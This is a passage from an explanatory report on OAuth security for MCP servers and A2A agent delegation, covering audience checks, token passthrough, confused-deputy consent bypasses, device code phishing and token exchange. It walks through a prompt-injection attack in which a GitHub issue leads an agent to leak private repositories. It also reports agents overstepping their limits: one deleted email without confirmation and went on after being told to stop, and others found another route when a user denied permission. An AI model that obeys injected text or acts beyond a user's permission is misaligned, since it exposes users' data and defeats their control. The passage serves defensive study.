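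If several MCP servers share a host and a client gives only the host's address when requesting a token, the token may work at all of them. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should therefore give the most specific address they can, such as `https://mcp.example.com/server/mcp`.

The client, the authorization server and the server receiving the token all have to do their part. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to always send the `resource` parameter, but older authorization servers ignore it. An MCP server that receives a token without an audience must verify in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject it. If the authorization server cannot record audiences, the MCP server's developers may be tempted to skip the check so that users can connect at all. In September 2026, WorkOS described both the parameter and the check as "still widely omitted", more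 than a year after MCP had made them compulsory.

### Forwarding the client's token

An MCP server may need to call another service. In the earlier example, a small software firm runs an MCP server that fetches Ana's events from the calendar company's programming interface. The easiest design is for the server to accept a token that the assistant obtained for the calendar company and attach it to the server's requests to that company. The firm then doesn't need to run a second OAuth flow or store any tokens.

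Model Context Protocol calls this token passthrough and forbids it. The firm's server would have to accept tokens meant for another service, so it could not use a token's audience to tell a legitimate token from one an attacker had obtained elsewhere. The calendar company might also assume that the firm had checked the token, when the firm had only forwarded it.

Forwarding also makes it harder to control access and investigate misuse. The calendar company's logs may show the firm's requests as coming from the assistant. The firm may be unable to read the token, and so unable to tell which client is calling. A client whose token works at the calendar company can call it directly, bypassing any limits or monitoring on the firm's server. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can steal the token and use it at the others.

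The firm's server must instead get its own token from the calendar company, either through a second OAuth flow or through token exchange, a standard way to trade one token for another. The firm may then store calendar tokens for all its users, which carries the same risk as the token stores at Heroku and Drift.

Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes a real case, at a company it does not name, in which the MCP server gave clients the credential for the service behind it. The server's access token contained the user's name and access key, so anyone who stole the token could call the company's API directly.

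### An earlier approval reused for a new client

An MCP server that follows the rule and gets its own token can still be a confused deputy if it uses a common workaround for client registration. Only 27 of the 660 authorization servers that Obsidian Security tested supported dynamic registration. A company whose login service doesn't support it often puts an MCP server in front as a proxy. Assistants register with the proxy, which acts as their authorization server, while the proxy uses a single fixed `client_id` at the company's login service.

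Suppose the software firm's server works this way and its `client_id` at the calendar company is `mcp-proxy`. An attacker can then get access to Ana's calendar like this:

1. Ana connects her assistant through the firm's server and approves `mcp-proxy` on the calendar company's page. The company remembers her approval.
2. The attacker registers his own client with the firm's server, using the redirect URI `https://attacker.example/callback`, and sends Ana an authorization link.
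3. Ana clicks the link. The firm's server redirects her browser to the calendar company, again as `mcp-proxy`.
4. The calendar company recognizes `mcp-proxy` and skips the approval page.
5. The firm's server receives the calendar company's code, exchanges it for a token, and sends a code of its own to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and reads Ana's calendar through the firm's server.

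Checking audiences does not stop this, because the attacker's token is meant for the firm's server and the firm's token is meant for the calendar company. Ana gave the firm's server access, and the server uses it on behalf of somebody she never approved. Token managers that share one `client_id` among agents have a similar flaw.

The proxy can prevent the attack by showing its own approval page for each new client before it redirects the browser. The Model Context Protocol requires that page to display the client's name, the access requested and the redirect URI. The proxy must also record which clients each user has approved.

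The payments company Square had an approval page on its MCP server, but Obsidian Security found a way around it. An attacker could open the link himself, approve his own client, and copy the address when the proxy redirected him to Square's login service. He could then send that address to a victim, whose browser would skip the approval page. Square would recognize the shared `client_id`, and the attacker would receive the code. One click from anyone who had used the MCP server before was enough to let him read that person's transaction history and bank account details.

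The remedy is the usual `state` check. The proxy sets a cookie when the user approves a client, and rejects the login service's response if it comes from a browser without the matching cookie. Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to set this cookie only after approval, because otherwise an attacker could get a valid cookie into the victim's browser without her seeing the approval page.

Even this cookie may not be enough, because it is not linked to a user account. An attacker who controls any subdomain of the proxy's site may be able to put their own cookie in the victim's browser. Obsidian Security demonstrated this against the MCP server of Wix, a website builder, in a local test that simulated control of a Wix subdomain. Giving the cookie a name that begins with `__Host-` prevents this attack, because browsers do not let one subdomain set such a cookie for another.

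Obsidian Security reported flaws of this kind to several companies in July and August 2025, and the companies fixed them in late September. Square's first fix restricted the redirect URIs that new clients could register, but clients registered before the fix could still carry out the attack. MCP's November 2025 revision added detailed guidance.

The mistake also appeared in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27124 FastMCP*, FastMCP's OAuth proxy lacked consent verification in versions before 3.2.0. Someone found the flaw while testing logins through GitHub. A flaw in such a component can affect every server that uses it.

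Client ID metadata documents could make many of these proxies unnecessary, because a company's own login service could identify each assistant without registering it first. But only three of the 78 MCP authorization servers that Obsidian Security checked supported these documents. A proxy that accepts them still needs its own approval page, since an attacker can publish one too.

### Weak checks on the second authorization flow

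Such intermediaries are common. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 MCP servers they tested were also OAuth clients of another service. (They also found that 81 servers failed the PKCE test, but that is a separate result.) Since 114 of the 119 let anyone register a client with any redirect URI, at least 76 of the 81 intermediaries must have done so. These servers meet one of the main conditions for the attack on Ana, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many reuse an earlier approval for a new client.

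In a comparison of the two OAuth flows on each MCP server, twelve servers used PKCE with the assistant but not in their own requests to the other service. An attacker who intercepts the other service's authorization code may be able to insert it into their own session with the MCP server.

Seven servers accepted altered routing information in `state`, which is also a flaw in how the two flows connect. The two flaws affected 18 servers in total, and only one server had both. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of coordinating two flows across separate systems. Each flow may look correct by itself, but the server must also make sure both belong to the same user and client.

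### Servers that do not distinguish between callers

An MCP server can also use the wrong user's token after both flows are complete. Suppose the software firm's server keeps Ana's calendar token in a single shared variable. When her colleague Ben asks for his events, the server uses Ana's token and shows him her events, even though nobody has stolen a token or forged a request.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. They collected 6,137 open-source MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and built a program to analyze the code. For each tool, the program traced the path from an incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or contacting another service, and looked for a check that applied to that call. If a check's effect was unclear from the code, the researchers tested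 it by running the server and calling the tool.

They classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. Their breakdown lists 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. If those are excluded, the insecure share is 53%. The insecure servers fall into three categories, but some servers appear in more than one:

| How the server handles authorization | Servers |
| --- | --- |
| It performs no check | 1,279 |
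| It checks once, stores the result and reuses it for later calls | 242 |
| It checks while running, but relies on shared memory or applies the check inconsistently | 1,639 |

Only 35% of popular servers, those with over 1,000 stars on GitHub, were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer. One example in the study is a server for the messaging service Slack that logs in once with a powerful token. Anyone who can call the server's tools can then read and post messages through the token's account.

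In a manually reviewed sample of 100 projects, the program detected 92% of authorization checks in Python code and 90% in JavaScript and TypeScript. When it misses a check, it may classify a safe server as insecure.

A bigger limitation is that Huang and colleagues assume the attacker can send requests to the server. Their collection includes servers that run as local processes, and a server that communicates with only one program on Ana's computer may not need to distinguish between callers. The 46.4% therefore describes how developers write MCP servers, not how many running services an attacker could exploit. The same code becomes dangerous when somebody exposes it to a network or lets several people share the server.

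Huang and colleagues blame the implementations, not the specification, but they note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not prescribe how a server should link stored authorization to a caller. For remote servers with authorization, MCP requires the client to send its token with every request. The server can use that token to identify the user, but it still has to choose the right stored credentials.

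The Model Context Protocol's current security guidance covers a closely related case, in which a server may give the client an identifier for work in progress, such as a shopping cart, and the client sends it back with later requests. The guidance forbids servers to treat possession of that identifier as proof of who is calling, and recommends storing the data under the user ID from the verified token. If the software firm stored calendar tokens the same way, the server would find no token under Ben's user ID and would ask him to connect his own calendar.

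## Scopes and consent

A token can have the right audience, belong to the right user and still allow more than the client needs. The 2012 standard specifies that scopes are sent as a space-separated list of labels, but leaves their meaning to each authorization server. Ana's calendar company could let `calendar.read` cover only the times when she is busy, or every event she has entered, including its notes, guests and attachments.

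### Permissions broader than the task

Many providers offer only a few broad scopes. One of Uber's features collects travel plans from flight confirmation emails, but it has to request access to the user's whole mailbox because Gmail offers no narrower scope that would work. Li, Tian and Jin (2026), who give this example in *OAuthHub*, installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for business software and compared the data each app requested with the data it needed for the features in its description. Fifty of the apps (81%) requested more than they needed, and most requested permission to read and change all data of a given kind.

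The researchers could not see the apps' source code, so if an app's description left out a feature, the app would seem to request more unnecessary access than it did. They also chose the apps for variety, so 81% is not an estimate for all OAuth apps.

They then surveyed 100 people about three apps. For each app, at least 91% understood that the usual permissions would give it full access to the relevant data, and over 40% said they would probably refuse. For the video-calling app Zoom, which requested access to their calendars, the share who would probably refuse fell from 42.5% to 12% when the request covered only the data the app needed. The requests were hypothetical and the respondents were paid to read them, so someone in a hurry to join a meeting may behave differently. But the answers suggest that many people understand broad requests and accept them because the only alternative is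 not to use the app.

MCP servers can also use credentials with more privileges than they need. *MAP* (2026) examined 272 code repositories for servers that work with SQL databases, looking for setup instructions that request more privileges than the code uses. One server reads only three tables of information about the database, but its instructions recommend a superuser account.

### Approving an attacker's request

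In consent phishing, an attacker gets a user to approve access for a program the attacker controls. The attacker may register the program under a misleading name, as in the Google Docs worm. He can also avoid registration through device code phishing, which exploits a login method for televisions, printers and other devices without a proper keyboard. The device shows a short code, which the user types into a browser on a phone or computer.

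Suppose Ana's calendar company offers this for a television app. An attacker could use it as follows:

1. His program sends the television app's `client_id` to the authorization server and asks to log in.
2. The server returns a short code for the user, a longer device code for the program, and the address of the page where the user should enter the short code.
3. He sends Ana the short code and the address, with a message that her password is about to expire.
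4. She opens her calendar company's real page, enters the code, logs in and approves.
5. His program has been asking the server every few seconds whether she has finished. It now receives an access token, and often a refresh token too.

Ana has confirmed the login on her phone as well, so multifactor authentication does not help. The server has no way to tell that the person who approved the request is not the one who started it. The checks from earlier sections do not help either:

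| Check | Consent phishing with the attacker's own client | Device code phishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redirect URI | It matches the address he registered | There is no redirect |
| PKCE | He made up the verifier himself | There is no authorization code to steal |
| `state` | His own client decides whether to check it | No browser returns to the client |
| Issuer | The response comes from the real server | His program contacts the real server directly |
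| Audience | He uses the token at the service it is for | The same |
| DPoP | The token is bound to his key | The same |

### The EvilTokens campaign

In 2026, criminals could buy this attack as a service called EvilTokens. It cost $1,500 to start and $500 a month, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026). Customers got 44 ready-made email themes and an AI assistant that read a victim's mailbox to work out who in the company could move money. Microsoft counted more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organizations between February and September, when its Digital Crimes Unit helped take the service's infrastructure offline.

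In April, Microsoft had analyzed a campaign linked to EvilTokens. The codes were valid for only 15 minutes, so a code written into an email would usually have expired before anyone read it. So the attackers generated a code when the victim opened their web page, which copied it to the clipboard and sent the victim to Microsoft's real login page. Anyone who was already logged in only had to paste the code and confirm. In some cases the attackers registered a new device on the victim's account within ten minutes, which gave them longer-lasting access.

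The attack does not depend on a programming error. After investigating an earlier campaign, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had found no vulnerability in its own code. It mainly advises organizations to block device code logins wherever they do not need them. Such attacks continued after EvilTokens was taken down. In November 2026 another operation registered 468 devices to 326 Microsoft 365 accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). Resetting a victim's password did not remove the attacker's access, which came from a token, so an administrator had to delete the device.

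MCP's login flow uses authorization codes, not device codes. But the authorization server behind an MCP server may offer device codes to other programs. An attacker could then use a device code to get a token for Ana's calendar, even if her assistant never uses device codes.

### Asking for Tuesday instead of the whole calendar

A narrower permission would limit what an attacker gains from such a trick, and what an honest client can do by mistake. In 2023 the IETF published Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), which let a client describe the access it wants in a structured form. If Ana asks her assistant when she is free on Tuesday, December 8, it could add this to its authorization request:

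```
authorization_details=[
  { "type": "calendar_events",
    "locations": ["https://mcp.calendar.example"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "start_date": "2026-12-08",
    "end_date": "2026-12-08" } ]
```

The standard defines the fields `type`, `locations` and `actions`. The calendar company defines the type `calendar_events` and its two date fields. The company's authorization server can then ask Ana whether the assistant may read her events on that Tuesday, and it returns the access she granted along with the token. If the assistant later asks for Wednesday's events, the calendar server refuses.

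All this takes much more work than adding a label. The provider has to design the types, explain them on its approval page and enforce them on every request. Li, Tian and Jin point out that it also has to keep older clients working and give developers a long time to switch. A provider can hardly anticipate every app's needs, since one may need only receipts from a mailbox and another only hotel bookings. Google Calendar took a smaller step by adding a scope that shows only when the user is free or busy.

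Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) also leave the central problem of scopes unsolved, because the standard does not define what a calendar request should contain. An assistant could not predict that an unfamiliar provider calls its field `start_date`. An older authorization server would ignore `authorization_details` and might issue a token with its default scope, which could cover the whole calendar. MCP does not list RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on, and its servers use ordinary scopes to tell clients what to request.

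Li, Tian and Jin propose OAuthHub, a system that does not depend on the providers to limit what an app receives. It keeps the broad token on the user's own phone or computer, filters the data there and passes on only what the app needs. In a test, eighteen computer science students wrote filters for it. On the researchers' own data, the filters removed 97% of calendar events and 96% of emails. Of 218 apps the researchers examined, only six needed access at times when the user's device might be off. However, app developers still have to choose to receive less data, and some make money from having more.

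### How MCP clients ask for more

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to limit permissions by having clients request them as needed. When Ana's assistant first contacts the calendar server without a token, the server should reply with the scopes it requires, such as `calendar.read`. If the reply doesn't include them, the assistant should request every scope in the server's published `scopes_supported` list. That list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic functions need, but if a developer lists every scope, clients that fall back on it will request them all.

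Suppose Ana now asks the assistant to add a dinner to her calendar. Its token allows only reading, so the server refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="calendar.write",
    resource_metadata="https://mcp.calendar.example/
        .well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The assistant then goes through what MCP calls step-up authorization:

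1. It adds `calendar.write` to the scopes it requested before.
2. It opens Ana's browser with a request for `calendar.read calendar.write`.
3. If she approves, it gets a new token and tries to add the dinner again.
4. If the server still refuses after a few attempts, it gives up.

The first step solves a problem that developers ran into under the earlier rules. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that requested only the scopes listed in the server's latest refusal. Such a client gains permission to write but loses permission to read. When it next tries to read, the server refuses, and the client swaps one permission for the other again, in an endless loop. The November 2025 revision did not specify whether clients should combine the scopes or replace them. The current revision makes clients responsible for combining them.

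### Why permissions tend to grow

Step-up authorization is better than requesting every scope at the start, because users don't have to grant write access unless they ask the assistant to change something. But MCP has no step for giving up a scope. Months after the dinner, the assistant may still have permission to change Ana's calendar, though she now only asks it to check when she is free. Under MCP's rules, a client requesting a new scope should also include the scopes it requested before, whether or not the user granted them. If Ana once refused write access, the assistant may ask for it again the next time it needs another permission.

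OAuth offers a partial remedy. When a client uses a refresh token, it can ask for an access token with fewer scopes than the user approved. The assistant could use a read-only token for most tasks and request a write token only when Ana wants to add something. This would limit what a thief could do with an access token, but the refresh token would keep the full permission, and MCP does not require clients to request narrower tokens.

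Ana can also withdraw access herself, if she remembers that she granted it. According to Li, Tian and Jin, most providers leave an app's access in place until the app has not used it for six months, and a few never end it. An assistant that checks a calendar every morning would never reach that limit. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) recommended automatically reviewing and revoking apps' access, including the individual permissions an app holds.

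Scopes can also grow as an MCP server changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes for each new feature and keep them after the feature is gone, but it does not measure how often this happens. No study appears to have tracked how MCP clients' scopes change over months of use, so the evidence for growth comes mainly from the rules and from older OAuth apps.

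### Whether repeated prompts make approval automatic

Assistants also ask for permission outside OAuth's approval page. MCP requires the AI application to get the user's consent before it calls a tool, although the protocol cannot enforce this. Many applications let the user allow one call or always allow the tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of "always allow" with a tool that searches files. A user who chooses it for a search of a folder of sales documents has also allowed the tool to search the rest of the disk, because the application stores the tool's name but not what it searched.

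People turn on automatic approval partly to escape the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it does not show how often automatic approval causes harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish.

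An experiment gives a less simple picture. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three arrangements:

- One group approved or refused every action.
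- In the second group, an AI model reviewed each action.
- The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

The third group saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 in the first, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the first group and 14.5 points lower than in the second. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant acted. They then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

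If the number of prompts alone made people careless, the first group should have done worst. Yan's results do not rule out fatigue, because the arrangements differed in other ways too and a single session cannot show what happens after months of prompts. But people often approved an unwanted action even when they saw fewer prompts, so MCP's step-up requests may offer weak protection even if they are rare. This is especially likely because Ana sees them in the middle of a task she wants the assistant to finish.

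### When an approved agent turns against its user

OAuth's safeguards depend on an approved client doing what its developer built it to do. Attackers have gotten around these safeguards before by building malicious clients or taking over legitimate ones. Prompt injection requires neither, since the attacker only has to get text into the model's input.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server, using accounts and repositories set up for the test:

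1. The attacker posts an issue, normally a bug report or a request, in a user's public code repository. It contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. The user asks an agent to look through the repository's open issues.
3. The agent reads the instructions and uses the user's token to open private repositories.
4. It puts private information into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone can read it.

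The agent is a confused deputy, and the user had permission to make every request that GitHub received. Blocking the client, as Google blocked the worm's client, would cut off all its honest users and leave the attacker free to try another agent.

A token limited to the public repository would have stopped this attack. Similarly, a token limited to Tuesday's events would keep the malicious meeting invitation from exposing a whole month of Ana's appointments. But narrow scopes work only when the task is narrow. If Ana wants the assistant to read and answer her mail, the token has to allow both reading and sending, and those two permissions are all an attacker needs to steal her messages.

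### Defenses outside the token

Instructing a model to act safely is not a reliable defense. In one case Yan describes, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email without confirmation and continued after she told it to stop. A separate program can check each tool call before it reaches the MCP server. Invariant Labs, for instance, proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session.

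ConLeash, the system that Li, Khabra and colleagues built, applies this idea more generally. For every call, it works out four things: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. It then compares these with what the user has already allowed:

- If the call stays within an earlier approval on all four points, ConLeash lets it through without a prompt.
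- If the call breaks a fixed rule, ConLeash blocks it, even if the user has approved the tool.
- Otherwise, it asks the user and offers choices of different breadth, such as one file or the folder around it.

Suppose Ana has allowed her assistant to read this week's events and has set a rule against sending calendar details to people outside her company. If the malicious invitation makes the assistant try to look up the whole month, ConLeash prompts her for approval first. If the assistant then tries to send the appointments to the stranger, ConLeash blocks the message. It also tracks sensitive data across calls, so the rule still applies if the assistant compresses a file before sending it.

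In tests on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls from 13 MCP servers, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the user's permission. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, or 95.5%. The 16 participants in a user study chose lasting permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often as they allowed a whole tool under the usual system.

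These tests covered agents that overstep their permissions, but not attackers who write text to get past the checks, and they excluded malicious MCP servers. An overstepping call looks much the same to ConLeash whether a mistake or an injected instruction caused it, so ConLeash should still give some protection against injected instructions. But an attacker can look for a harmful action that stays within the limits. If Ana lets the assistant send calendar details to colleagues, an attacker who takes over a colleague's account can have the details sent there.

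Programs of this kind must also identify what each tool does. Yan built one that uses an AI model to classify tools based on their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 tools chosen to include difficult cases, it identified the main action correctly for 90%, but matched human reviewers on the full set of actions for only 69%. The MCP server supplies the descriptions, and a malicious server can describe a tool that deletes events as one that lists them. Yan did not test the program against such deception.

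Both systems still fall back on asking the user, which has the weaknesses that Yan's experiment found. *Let the Agent Do It?* also notes that agents look for another way to finish a task when a user denies them permission. If Ana refuses to let the assistant search her mail for a restaurant's address, it may look in her files instead.

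## Delegation from one agent to another

An assistant may also hand part of a task to another company's agent. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to book a trip to Lisbon. The assistant passes the job to a travel company's agent, which asks a third company's booking agent to reserve a flight and a hotel for days when Ana is free. To find those days, the booking agent has to read her calendar.

The calendar server now receives a request from a program Ana has never heard of. It has to identify whose calendar to open, which program sent the request and what Ana permitted. Ana also needs a way to stop all three agents if she changes her mind. If the agents pass her original token along, the calendar server cannot distinguish the booking agent from the assistant, and MCP forbids such forwarding. If the booking agent instead has its own account with access to many people's calendars, the server can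 identify the agent but has to rely on it to report which user the request is for and what that user permitted. A false message from the travel agent could then make the booking agent read the calendar of somebody who never asked for a trip.

### Exchanging one token for another

Since 2020, OAuth has had a standard way to avoid both problems. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, let a service trade a token it has received for a new one that is meant for the next service. To keep the example simple, suppose the calendar company's login service issues tokens for every service involved in Ana's trip. Her assistant sends the travel agent a token with these contents:

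```
{ "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-8120",
  "aud": "https://travel.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "scope": "calendar.read trip.book",
  "exp": 1796468600 }
```

The travel agent cannot use this token at the booking agent, because the audience is wrong. It therefore becomes a client itself and sends the token to the authorization server:

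```
POST /token
Host: login.calendar.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://booking.example
&scope=calendar.read trip.book
&subject_token=V2c8
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=N5d1
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

`subject_token` is the token from the assistant and represents Ana. `actor_token` identifies the travel agent. The authorization server validates both, applies its own policy and returns a new token in one of two forms.

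With impersonation, the new token identifies only Ana. The booking agent cannot distinguish the travel agent from her, and a log of the request shows her user ID alone. With delegation, the token also contains an `act` (actor) claim, which identifies the program that is acting for her:

```
{ "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-8120",
  "aud": "https://booking.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read trip.book",
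  "exp": 1796465300,
  "act": { "sub": "https://travel.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/client.json" } } }
```

The booking agent makes the same kind of exchange before it contacts the calendar server, and asks only for permission to read:

```
{ "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-8120",
  "aud": "https://mcp.calendar.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
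  "exp": 1796465120,
  "act": { "sub": "https://booking.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://travel.example",
      "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/client.json" } } } }
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and each nested `act` identifies an earlier one. The calendar server can now determine that the booking agent is making the request on Ana's behalf, and that the request came from her assistant through the travel agent.

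The authorization server can also control which programs join the chain. If it puts a `may_act` claim for `https://travel.example` in the assistant's token, it can refuse to let any other program exchange that token.

### What token exchange leaves open

In this example the rights shrink at the last step only because the booking agent asked for less. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scopes and lifetimes to reduce abuse, but they do not require the new token to carry fewer rights than the old one. An authorization server could therefore add `calendar.write` at the second exchange and still follow the standard. A client can also ask for more than it intends. If the travel agent names two scopes and two services in one exchange, it is requesting both scopes at both services.

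The standard requires the calendar server to base its decision only on Ana's part of the token and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. Suppose the calendar company trusts the booking agent but knows that criminals have taken over the travel agent. The calendar server can see the travel agent in the token, but under the standard it may not refuse the request for that reason. The authorization server would have to refuse the exchange, and the standard does not specify how it should decide.

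Stopping the agents is harder still. A token exchange doesn't closely link the new token to the old one. If Ana revokes her assistant's access, the booking agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the authorization server's developers have built a way to pass on the revocation. In one of the standard's examples, the token lasts a minute, so the delay is unimportant. In others it lasts an hour, which is long enough for an agent to copy a calendar.

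The standard also lets an authorization server accept token exchange requests from clients that don't identify themselves, but it warns that anyone who steals one token could then trade it for others.

Two drafts from 2026 try to fill some of these gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that implementations have no common rules for extending, disclosing and validating the path from one actor to the next. They define six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the path each service can see. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format for actors in several kinds of token and a standard way to mark what kind of entity an actor is. Until services agree on conventions like these, two companies that both support token exchange may still be unable to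 interpret each other's chains.

The example also assumed a single authorization server, but the three companies would normally each have their own. For this case, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a two-step exchange. The booking agent first trades its token at its own authorization server for a signed grant. It then presents the grant to the calendar company's authorization server, which issues an access token for the calendar. Before the agents can cooperate, somebody must set up the second server to trust the first one's signature.

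### What A2A requires of each agent

A2A carries the task from the assistant to the travel agent and then to the booking agent. It requires a server to authenticate every request, but this rule covers one connection at a time. The rule does not require the travel agent to use token exchange or to tell the booking agent on whose behalf it is calling.

Version 1.0 gives agents a clearer format for describing themselves, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* stresses that an Agent Card is not an authorization decision. An agent's operator still has to validate credentials, decide which cards to trust and restrict which other agents it can reach. If one agent serves several customers, the operator must also ensure that each caller gets only its own customer's data.

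A2A does let an agent pause a task and ask its caller for more authorization, by setting the task's state to `auth-required`. The booking agent could use this state to tell the travel agent that it needs access to Ana's calendar. A2A again leaves developers to decide how the travel agent obtains a suitable credential.

The design also hides the chain of delegation from the user who started it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a principle, meaning that agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools. This lets competing companies work together without exposing their software. But Ana's assistant may have no record that the travel agent has passed part of the job to another agent, so it cannot show her whose access to revoke.

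Suppose the travel agent calls the booking agent with an API key and writes "Ana, user-8120, is travelling" in the message. This call can conform to A2A. The key is genuine, but it identifies only the company that is calling. If the booking agent accepts the message as proof that it may act for Ana, it repeats the mistake of the apps that treated any valid Facebook token as a login, which was to rely on a real credential for something it did not establish.

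Like the OAuth standard of 2012, A2A also leaves the meaning of permissions to each service and has no rule that ties a token to its audience. A careful developer can fill both gaps by using OAuth with its later extensions. Zhou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested MCP servers, so their results do not show how many A2A developers do this.

### When an employer approves the connections

Within a company, the employer can settle many of these questions for everybody. MCP has an optional extension for this, which relies on the employer's identity provider, the service through which employees log in to their work applications. Parecki proposed the extension in June 2025, in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, and Carleton (2026) announced on June 18, 2026, in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, that it was stable.

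Suppose Ana's calendar belongs to her job, and her employer has approved both the assistant and the calendar's MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes a flow that would work like this:

1. Ana logs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider. The assistant keeps the ID token from this login.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider to exchange the ID token for a signed grant addressed to the calendar company's authorization server.
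3. The identity provider checks the employer's rules, for example whether Ana's department may use this server. If the rules forbid it, the flow ends here.
4. The assistant sends the grant to the calendar company's authorization server, which checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time.
5. That server returns an access token, and the assistant uses it as usual.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend a two-step exchange between companies. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) is a specialized version of that exchange.

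Ana sees no approval page for the calendar or any other server her employer has enabled. According to Model Context Protocol, this means new employees don't have to connect services one by one, and it stops people from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Administrators get a single record of who may use what. The calendar company's authorization server also doesn't send a code through Ana's browser, so at that stage an attacker has no redirect URI to tamper with and no code to steal.

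Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Visual Studio Code supports it too. The first servers to support it included those of Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. But an employer benefits only if its identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all work together, and the Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to collect reports of combinations that fail.

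The drawback is that much more depends on the identity provider. An attacker who can log in there as Ana could connect an approved client to every server her employer allows her to use, without tricking her into approving each one. An attacker with an administrator's account could change the rules for all employees, and one with the provider's signing key could write grants in anyone's name. A mistake in the rules would also affect everyone they cover. Employers already accept much of this risk for ordinary logins, and they can guard one service more closely than hundreds of separate approvals. With the extension, however, a break-in at the identity provider also gives the attacker access through agents that can read and change a lot of data quickly.

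Central control makes it easier to cut off someone who leaves the company. Under the Model Context Protocol, revocation at the identity provider is supposed to take effect immediately across all clients. The identity provider can stop issuing new grants. But the calendar company issued the access token, and its server may accept that token until it expires unless someone also tells the company to cancel it.

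The extension covers the connection between an employee's client and an MCP server. If that server is itself an agent that calls another company, the employer's rules do not automatically apply to that call.

### The case for extending existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues argue that developers can build longer chains from standards that already exist. They treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that needs an identity of its own. Companies already give their internal programs such identities, often with a system called SPIFFE. The travel agent's identifier might look like this:

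```
spiffe://travel.example/agents/planner
```

The agent also gets a short-lived credential tied to a secret key, so that it can prove the identifier belongs to it. It uses that credential to identify itself to an authorization server and request an access token. The token contains the agent's identifier as `client_id` and Ana's as `sub`, and resource servers must take both into account. The model itself must never have access to these credentials, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make it reveal them.

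Inside one company, a request may pass through a dozen programs. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the company swap the incoming access token for a transaction token, which is valid for one operation with fixed details. If the booking agent's transaction token covers a hotel room for €180, a thief who finds it in a log cannot use it to book a room for €1,800.

Services can stop a chain of delegation by using the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for notifying one another about security events. When the calendar company learns that someone has taken over the travel agent, it can send a notice. Only services that have subscribed will receive it, and they must then stop relying on the affected tokens.

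Under their draft, Ana's click on "allow" in her assistant's own window does not count as authorization. The agent has to turn it into an approval that the authorization server records. The draft suggests sending a request to Ana's phone, but Kasselman and colleagues concede that this method suits requests the client starts and fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task.

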